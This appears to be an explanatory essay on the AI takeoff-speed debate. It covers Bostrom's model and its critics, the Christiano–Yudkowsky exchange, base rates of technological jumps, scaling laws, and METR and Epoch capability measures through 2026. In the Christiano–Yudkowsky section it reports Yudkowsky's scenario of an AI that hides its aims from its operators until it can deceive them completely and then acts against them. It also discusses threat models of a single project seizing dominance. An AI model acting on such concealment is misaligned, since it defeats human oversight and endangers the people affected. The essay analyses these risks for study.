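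To justify assuming that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom appealed to Moore's law and to past software advances. He supposed that roughly constant effort had been doubling the capacity of systems every 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

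Whether it has depends on how one measures the gains. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew by a factor of about three million over those 43 years. A doubling in 2014 therefore added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971 but took eighteen times as much research, so the research needed per added transistor fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed, and his equation would still give faster-than-exponential growth. But if each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, as it has tended to add a fixed number of points to chess ratings, then recalcitrance has risen eighteenfold, and a system whose effort was proportional to its intelligence would soon slow down.

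Thorstad's case is therefore stronger when he questions the measure of intelligence. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* likewise says that the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is his neglect of what intelligence is. MIRI answers that his conclusion never required intelligence to be a single number. That defends the conclusion against this objection, but it also means that the equation can't support any particular takeoff speed. Later models often avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by counting the labour that AI systems can supply.

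### Diet, drugs, genes and organisations

Bostrom thought recalcitrance was fairly high on every route that did not involve machine intelligence. Better food raises intelligence where people are severely malnourished, but most countries have already made these gains. Giving more food to people who already eat enough only makes them gain weight. Education was probably also reaching diminishing returns. Drugs might get easier to improve before they got harder, because pharmacologists had paid little attention to enhancing healthy brains and still lacked much basic knowledge.

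Genetic enhancement would follow a similar course with larger gains. It is very hard at first because the only method is selective breeding over many generations. Cheap genetic testing and embryo selection would make it easier, until the best existing gene variants were in wide use and researchers had to find new ways to modify genes. Embryo selection requires in vitro fertilisation, which would slow its adoption.

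Bostrom rules out a fast or moderate takeoff by this route mainly because children take years to grow up, a delay that is hard to express in his equation. Recalcitrance measures how much effort a gain takes, but no amount of effort will turn a newborn into a researcher within a year. Effort also can't shorten other steps with a fixed duration, so a route can be slow even if its recalcitrance is low.

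The evidence of high recalcitrance is more direct for organisations. People already put vast effort into improving them, yet the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year, according to Grace's summary of the chapter. Bostrom thought the internet might be easier to improve for a time. He expected links between brains and computers to be very hard to develop at first.

### When machines become easy to improve

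Human intelligence may become easier to improve with drugs or genetics for a time, but the benefits would still arrive slowly because clinical work takes time and children take years to grow up. Bostrom thought machine intelligence might become easier to improve at around human level, just as more effort was going into it. This timing is central to his case for a fast or moderate takeoff.

For emulation, the reason was that the work would switch from scanning brains to editing software. Engineers could also organise copies in new ways, though regulation might make progress harder again. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, for instance from using simpler models of neurons, but sees no reason to think progress would continue to superintelligence.

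A comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an earlier set of notes from the same group, gives another reason why emulation might cause a jump. Technology usually improves in small steps, but emulation would in effect take a finished design from evolution. If an advanced civilisation had locked its nanotechnology in a nearby vault, people might get better at picking locks gradually, but their nanotechnology could leap ahead on the day they opened the vault. The commenter finds it odd that people also expect a jump from AI they design themselves, since this explanation does not apply there.

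Few leading researchers expected emulation to reach superintelligence first. The same notes report a survey by Müller and Bostrom on which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors chose emulation, compared with 46% of those at conferences on artificial general intelligence. Bostrom considered AI the most plausible route, according to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015).

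He gave several reasons why AI might become easy to improve at that point. One was that a single missing insight might hold up a program that was otherwise ready. A system might also have both a specialised method and general reasoning, and use whichever works better. If general reasoning starts out weaker but improves faster, the system seems to improve little until general reasoning overtakes the specialised method, and then its progress suddenly speeds up. Once a program could understand what it read, it might absorb much of what people had written. Its owners could also buy far more hardware.

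Brian Tomasik replied to these points in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering. He defended a "soft" takeoff, by which he meant that AI would transform society as a whole through many small advances. He used "soft" to describe how continuous the change would be and who would take part in it, more than how long it would take.

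Tomasik knew of hardly any precedent for a single insight that produced an enormous gain. Nuclear weapons came closest, and he thought they might be an outlier. He thought the best advances in machine learning might halve error rates, which is commercially valuable but far less than the argument requires. Thorstad adds that Bostrom shows only that such an insight is possible. Tomasik also rejected the idea that gains might go unnoticed until a system passed some threshold, because developers measure performance constantly.

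The missing insight is also the only one of these reasons that would not depend on how developers had treated the program earlier. Grace asks why anybody would build a human-level AI that could read at enormous speed but had not already read most of the internet. Similarly, if computers are cheap and adding more improves the program, its developers should already be using many of them. She concludes that developers will probably have exploited both reading and hardware before the AI reaches human level, and that each is a one-time gain anyway.

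One commenter on her notes replied that perhaps a program below some level of ability can't read at all, so the text remains unused until a program reaches that level. But the same commenter saw that somebody must then explain why reading should start so suddenly. Tomasik thought it would not start suddenly. Before a program could read like a ten-year-old, another would read like a six-year-old, and its owners would already have given it the internet, because companies release products when even modest improvements give them an advantage.

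A one-off gain could still matter a great deal, for example if spare hardware made a project's researchers a thousand times more productive for two years. Tomasik makes a similar concession about the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them, which he considers perhaps the strongest arguments for a rapid takeoff. So the objection that a gain is one-off counts against growth that keeps accelerating, but much less against a single very large step.

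### Whether effort would explode

Bostrom expected optimization power to rise in two stages. First, a system that reached human level would attract money and researchers. Later it might pass the "crossover", after which most of its further improvement would come from its own work.

Grace uses Google to show how far an ordinary organisation is from this point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback would become large only if Google's products did most of its employees' work.

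Grace considers this the weakest step in Bostrom's case. He gives reasons to expect more effort at human level, but doesn't estimate how much more, or how much the project needs to reach crossover. Many projects receive more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world. Grace also looked for evidence that money speeds up research, using renewable energy as her example. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, yet the measures of progress she found followed surprisingly straight lines. This is only one example, and it comes from an industry that has to build physical equipment, whereas developers scaling up AI models can spend money directly on a larger training run.

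Tomasik expected the surge of interest to come well before AI reached human level, because companies and armies would not ignore an AI that was close to it. He guessed that funding for hardware might rise tenfold, or fiftyfold in an all-out arms race. Fiftyfold looks far too low for the whole rise, given that the compute behind leading systems grew 65,000-fold between 2012 and 2020. But he was right that people would spend heavily before AI reached human level, and the money spent by then can't also produce a surge afterward.

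He also questioned why self-improvement should be faster than improvement by people. In 2014 human engineers were working on programs far less intelligent than themselves, which should be easier than improving something as intelligent as they are. If so, a program that takes over its own development may at first progress more slowly than it did when people were developing it. In the equations, exponential growth at rate *kI* is slower than linear growth at rate *c* until *I* exceeds *c*/*k*. Bostrom would reply that the two efforts add up, since the engineers can keep working after the system begins to help.

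Thorstad's points about limits are harder to answer. He expects bottlenecks, such as steps that nobody can speed up, and he expects good ideas to become harder to find, whoever is looking for them. For example, companies obtained more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that if AI automates AI research, feedback could outweigh these diminishing returns. Thorstad's argument does not rule that out, but he puts the burden of proof on those who expect very fast growth over many orders of magnitude. Bostrom's chapter does not meet that burden because it offers mostly possibilities.

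### From speed to a single dominant project

Bostrom used his conclusion about speed to predict who would control superintelligence. If takeoff takes a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. The leader might then use its advantage to form what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If takeoff lasts decades, rivals can catch up, states can intervene, and several powers are more likely to share the technology.

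Secrecy also depends on the speed of the takeoff. Bostrom thought that news of a project would get out if the takeoff lasted decades, but that a small group might keep it secret if the takeoff lasted only months. Even then, intelligence agencies would probably be watching the most promising projects, and a government could take one over.

A leader's advantage over a rival depends on the shape of the growth curve as well as the speed of growth. If the rival follows exactly the same path three months behind, the leader is always 12% ahead when both double every 18 months, and always at about 8,000 times the rival's level when both double every week. On the curve in Bostrom's illustration, the lead grows over time. It is 28% when the rival starts. When the leader reaches ten times its starting level, the rival is at 4.3 times, and when the leader reaches a thousand times, the rival is at eight.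 Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also warns that faster self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

These figures assume that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Brundage quotes Hanson repeating his 2008 objection that intelligence has many parts and no single place to improve it. Tomasik cites the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who argued that an AI trying to become a world power alone would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, and that it would do better to specialise and sell its services.

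Bostrom's partial answer was that the rest of the world may have more research ability in total, but most of it is not working on this particular system. Tomasik thought the outcome then depended on how many people the necessary advance would require. About fifteen people built IBM's quiz-playing program Watson in roughly four years, but they relied on tools that millions of others had made, and a leap to world power would be a far larger advance than Watson.

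A slow takeoff also does not guarantee that power will stay divided. Tomasik expected a soft takeoff but thought a singleton was likely in the long run, because a ruler whose servants are computers can reprogram them to obey and so need not fear a revolt. A project that could dominate might also choose not to. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use it to destroy the Soviet Union.

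### What language models had already read

One of Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance was that machines could learn from existing text, which applied to language models more directly than his other reasons did. He was right that such text would save a great deal of work. Programs learned grammar, facts, programming and some reasoning from text that people had written for one another, without anybody having to enter this knowledge by hand.

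Bostrom was wrong about when developers would use this advantage. In his account, a program first learns to understand text and then reads the internet, but language models learned to understand text by reading the internet. Their ability to read improved gradually, much as Tomasik predicted, so developers used up much of the advantage while their systems were still below human level. It sped up progress to human level, but it can't also produce a sudden jump above that level.

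Some of the advantage may remain, because a better system might learn more from the same books than its predecessors did, and companies hold large amounts of private text. AI systems can also generate new material to learn from, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. This works best where a program can check its own results, as in games, mathematics and some programming. But producing this material takes compute, so it is not an overhang of the kind Bostrom described, which would already be available when a system could first read at a human level.

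The idea of a missing insight fits language models less well. The transformer was important, but it did not complete a system that was otherwise ready, and developers needed years of larger training runs to get the most out of it. Hardware fits in part. Buying more of it did improve the models, as Bostrom expected, but companies bought more throughout development instead of waiting for human level. Grace's objection therefore holds for much of the text and for the hardware used in training. It doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument about crossover, because a system can't contribute most of the research on its successor until it is good enough to do that research.

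## 2018–2021: gradual takeoff argued for machine learning itself

Grace and Tomasik had answered Bostrom by pointing out that developers would use spare hardware and existing text as soon as either improved their programs. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano turned this point into a general argument about speed. Hanson's best-known gradual scenario depended on brain emulation, so people who expected neural networks to come first could easily dismiss it. Christiano's argument instead applies to any AI that companies can build and sell in a cruder form first.

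### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano argued that people will probably build a slightly worse AI before they build an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI would raise economic growth and military power almost as much. The incredibly intelligent one would therefore arrive in a world that earlier AI had already transformed.

Investors' search for profit supports the argument for gradual takeoff. Suppose a project can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have raised $5 billion for an AI that could merely transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. A project can jump far ahead only if everyone else has missed that opportunity.

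This is less likely in a field where many people are already spending heavily. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expected the industry to have put trillions of dollars into research by the time it mattered, leaving few easy gains at the frontier. His forecast of gradual change depends on investment growing gradually too. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

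He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while doubling in one year requires 100%. World output was growing by 3 or 4% a year when he and Yudkowsky talked. In the fast takeoff he argued against, growth would go from 3% to 3,000% a year without a period of 30% growth in between.

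### A slow takeoff that lasts a few years

Suppose world output takes four years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Length of doubling | Growth per year | Years since the four-year doubling began |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 19% | 4 |
| 2 years | 41% | 6 |
| 1 year | 100% | 7 |
| 6 months | 300% | 7.5 |

This takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense, although economic growth rises from 19% to 300% in less than eight years. In Bostrom's sense, a takeoff that took a few years from human parity would be moderate. "Slow" had thus changed from describing how long takeoff lasts to describing what happens before the fastest growth.

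The test also has a sharp cut-off. If output grew by 15% a year for a decade, it would quadruple, but rise by only 75% in any four years. If it then doubled in a single year, the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, despite the ten years of extraordinary growth before it.

The researcher Tom Davidson has modelled a takeoff of this kind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%.

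Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only if one assumes everyone expects superintelligence at the same time. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so they may also expect AI's large effects to come later.

### Chimpanzees, missing ingredients and thresholds

Yudkowsky wrote a section-by-section reply to the essay before he and Christiano talked in September 2021. MIRI (2021) published the exchange that November. Much of it is about the arguments for a jump that Christiano had tried to answer.

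Christiano considered human evolution the best of these arguments. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power plants. He replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or develop technology, and a trait can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. He expected AI's usefulness to rise more steadily because engineers will try to make it useful from the start.

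Yudkowsky thought the example shows something about which minds are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could also master nuclear physics, by adding relatively few genes to an ape. A small change in design can therefore give a mind abilities in many fields at once, and AI developers might come across such a change too. In his view, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of humanity's impact.

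*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims in Christiano's reply: that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured the ability to accumulate culture all along, and that people will keep optimising AI for whatever makes it more capable. Observers can check the second claim by watching what developers do, but they can't observe the alternative evolutionary history that the first describes. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. If the main cause was that humans could learn from each other's discoveries, as Hanson thought, language models gained much of that ability when they began learning from human writing, well before they reached human level.

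Christiano also doubted that AI was missing a single ingredient without which nothing would work. He thought such cases were rare in history, and that AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the transformer and DeepMind's AlphaGo as counterexamples. Christiano answered that the transformer helped significantly but was not a huge jump compared with continuing to make models larger. He attributed AlphaGo to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led, and thought it amounted to a few years of progress, though he admitted he didn't know the history in much detail.

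Other arguments rely on a threshold, such as the point where an AI becomes general enough to learn anything given enough time. Christiano expected designers to accept higher costs or slower systems to get this ability early, so the first general AIs would be weak. Yudkowsky found that very plausible but insufficient, because the owners of a weak general system might give it a hundred times as much compute, and the argument doesn't guarantee that it would take them years to reach a dangerous level of capability.

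Christiano answered that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with a reactor whose *k* is close to 1, and thought the mediocre AI might come only a month, or even an hour, earlier.

Christiano had a better reply in the conversation, about when AI would overtake human researchers. Suppose people need a year to make AI systems twice as useful. When AI first contributes as much as they do, it must be improving those systems at about the same pace, so together they need only six months for the next doubling. The one after that might take three. Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. His argument still allowed for an intelligence explosion, since these intervals shrink as quickly as those in Yudkowsky's 1996 article. But he expected them to start at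 about a year, which would give people some warning.

The reply assumes that people use AI in research as soon as it helps. Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use it, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could measure the overall pace of AI research well enough to say when a machine had matched it.

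### How often technologies have jumped

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued largely from examples, and each could find some that supported his view. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020), researchers at AI Impacts had looked for a base rate of sudden jumps. They collected inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, found historical data on related measures, and extrapolated the earlier trends. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, recorded those of more than ten years, and called those of more than a hundred "large". They then judged by eye whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend.

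| What the trend contained | Number of trends, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| A jump of more than ten years | 20 |
| A jump of more than a hundred years | 15 |
| A jump of more than a hundred years that clearly left the earlier trend | 12 |

Only ten events produced all the jumps in the last row. These events, which Grace (2020) describes in *Discontinuous progress in history*, include an Egyptian pyramid, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor.

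The researchers treated the 32% figure (12 of 38 trends) as a loose upper bound because they chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it is not the chance of a jump in AI. Some trends also covered thousands of years, and large, clear jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years of a trend. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the share 8%.

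The pattern of jumps gives Christiano some support. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Features also jumped more often than measures of how well something did its main job. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but it is unclear whether they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion. If AI developers aim for overall usefulness, it may improve more smoothly than many of the abilities behind it. The two AI trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and accuracy in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won. Neither had a jump of more than ten years, though the image-recognition trend had only two years of earlier data.

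One of Grace's cases shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes improved in speed and range after 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 one did, crossing about four times as fast as the best liner. Similarly, an AI could improve at a job for years, with its work worth little until it could do the whole job reliably. But people who watched the right measure could have seen such a jump coming. Grace thinks someone following rockets in the 1950s could have predicted that military payloads would suddenly cross the ocean much faster.

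A jump may also be the start of faster progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace cautioned that this was a quick observation that needed checking.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied Christiano's test to economic history. Using estimates of world output, Kokotajlo and his colleagues checked whether each doubling followed one that had taken no more than four times as long. They found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, after farming began, with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less.

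By this test, the Industrial Revolution was slow, although it made growth many times faster. The data for prehistory are so sparse that the exceptions could easily be wrong, especially the earlier one. If they are right, the spread of farming is a precedent for a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, and industrialisation for a slow one. One precedent for each is very little evidence for predicting a third transition.

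### Ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky did not think world output was the right thing to watch. He expected it to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. In his scenario, growth never reaches 30% a year, and everyone is dead by the time the AI starts to transform the world.

He thought regulation would keep weaker AI from having much effect on output. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, so designing one in an hour would help little if permission to sell it took years. He expected similar obstacles to building houses, and thought an AI capable enough to overcome them all would already be dangerous. Christiano replied that there was plenty to build besides houses, including factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them.

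Yudkowsky also argued that a small gain in ability could change what an AI does. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to behave well, because they might catch it, but once it is certain it can hide everything, it can act on its plans. Its ability to deceive might improve smoothly up to the day it acts against them. This argument assumes that the AI has hidden aims, an assumption that Christiano's economic argument doesn't address.

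Investors might also overlook the approach that matters. Far more money went into other ways of travelling than into the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and a team of about 15 people made AlphaGo while other companies spent billions on other software. Somebody might likewise put $1 billion into the right kind of AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky could imagine AI developing as chips do, through many small improvements that competitors all pursue, but he saw no reason to assume it. Christiano agreed that individual projects often leap forward when they learn a new trick, but he expected such leaps to be rare at the frontier, where the leading projects would already have used the easy tricks.

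Kokotajlo also rejected output as a measure of takeoff. He argued that people could lose their last chance to influence the outcome well before or well after growth accelerates, and thought before was more likely. Also, if progress is uneven, much of what AI can do doesn't show up in output. Suppose AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods, by cost, ten times cheaper and leaves the other half unchanged. The basket's cost falls from $100 to $55, so the same resources buy 82% more baskets. If the first half became 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket's cost would fall only to about $50, and the same resources would buy about twice as many baskets as at the start.

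These objections weaken Christiano's test more than his argument. A slightly worse AI could still come first and be valuable, even if its value appeared in company revenues or military power before world output. Yudkowsky's points about concealment and neglected approaches challenge the argument itself, because they are reasons the slightly worse AI might have much less effect.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on. Christiano suggested that Codex, OpenAI's program for writing code, might quickly reach a value somewhere below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky, having allowed for both outcomes, could not later claim that events had proved him right. Christiano also expected competition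 to erode Nvidia's high markup on its chips, and the company to do worse than others exposed to AI. That prediction failed, and Nvidia has since become one of the world's most valuable companies.

In a later conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, would falsify Christiano's view as applied to current AI, because DeepMind had worked hard on the same problem. But nobody stood to earn much from playing Atari well, so the result was a poor test of an argument based on investors chasing profits.

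Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before the world ended. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's forecast coming true. As Christiano pointed out, Yudkowsky could not win a bet on this until the world ended. Continued ordinary growth would fit Yudkowsky's forecast, but it would also fit Christiano's if takeoff had not yet begun.

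## 2020–2026: how smooth and how fast progress under scaling has been

Christiano expected steadily growing investment to produce steadily improving AI, with few large leaps at the frontier. Companies have since trained neural networks on exponentially growing amounts of compute, and how gradual the results look depends on the measure. The networks' errors in predicting text have fallen very smoothly. Broad measures of ability have climbed without sudden leaps equal to several years of progress, though they have climbed faster since 2024. Scores on individual tests have sometimes risen from almost zero to almost perfect in little more than a year.

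### Prediction error

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss falls as a power of each input, provided the other inputs are not in short supply. For compute *C*, spent efficiently, the law is roughly

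*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Returns to compute diminish steeply but predictably. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with two inputs, the number of adjustable values in the network (*N*) and the number of tokens it learns from (*D*):

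*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the network and its training data were, because no model can predict text perfectly. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce these constants, and they estimated different ones for the same kind of formula.

Kaplan's team had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger networks. Hoffmann's team found that network size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla. It had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and learned from nearly five times as much text, for about the same compute. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94, a difference of 3%, but Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on an exam covering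 57 subjects.

Developers can also use scaling laws to predict a model's loss before training it. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described predicting GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. Smooth increases in inputs have clearly produced smooth improvements in loss. But the formula doesn't show what a model with a loss of 1.94 can do that a model with a loss of 1.99 can't.

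### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then their scores rose sharply. If dangerous abilities arrived this way, nobody could foresee them from a smooth loss curve.

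Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models did slightly better than chance.

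For example, suppose a task has twenty steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time then completes the task with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

| Reliability per step | Success on twenty steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

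A seemingly modest rise in accuracy per step, from 90% to 99%, can turn a system that usually fails at multi-step tasks into one that usually succeeds. It cuts the error rate tenfold, so the model can complete tasks about ten times as long.

Schaeffer and his co-authors were right that sudden success need not mean a sudden change inside the model. The success is still sudden for a customer who needs a correct sum, or for a bank whose defences fail only when an attacker gets every step right. But somebody who tracks the reliability of single steps could predict when whole tasks will start to work.

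### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system attempts each task about six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time people need. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

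METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The horizon grows about 3-fold in a year at the first rate and about 17-fold at the second.

The faster figure depends a good deal on where the trend starts and how METR fits it. Globaia, an organisation that charts global trends, gives a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described correcting a mistake that had inflated 50% horizons, more for recent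 models than for older ones. The correction cut some recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR's results also provide a check on the twenty-step example. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, so the model's 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes. Failures are therefore not spread evenly over the work, and the horizon averages over very uneven abilities. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

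### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, so the research group Epoch AI combines more than fifty of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is like comparing pupils who sat different exams. Each model has an ability *θ*, each benchmark has a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, and the model's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))). Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the scores. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch refits the scale as new results arrive, which can move older scores by a few points.

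| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | – |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times while the index rose 29 points, or roughly four points per doubling. The horizon figures come from a summary in the newsletter Understanding AI. The agreement between the two measures is some reassurance that neither result is just a product of its method, though both rely heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check.

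Both measures also rise faster than they used to. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score grew by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a smaller acceleration, of about 40%, in METR's time horizons and dates it to October 2024.

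### Steep climbs on single tests

The formula behind the index explains why progress on one benchmark can look explosive while the index climbs steadily. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Each additional point of ability multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, so scores rise slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top.

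Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, is the hardest part of that benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on this tier, GPT-5.5 about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, so most of the climb took less than seven months. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

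The rise in index scores can account for most of that climb. Opus 4.5 scores 150.0 on the index and Fable 5 scores 162.5. If Opus 4.5 solved 10% of the problems, the odds of success rose 66-fold over those 12.5 points. A curve of the form the index uses, fitted to these two results, predicts that GPT-5.5, with a score of 158.7, would solve 67%. It actually solved about 75%. This is a weak test because it covers only three models, and especially because FrontierMath also contributes to the index. But the speed of the climb alone is no reason to suspect a sudden change in underlying ability.

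Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to reconcile with gradual progress. The benchmark puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it can remember. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI, but only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 32-point gap between Astra and Claude Opus 5, the best model six weeks earlier.

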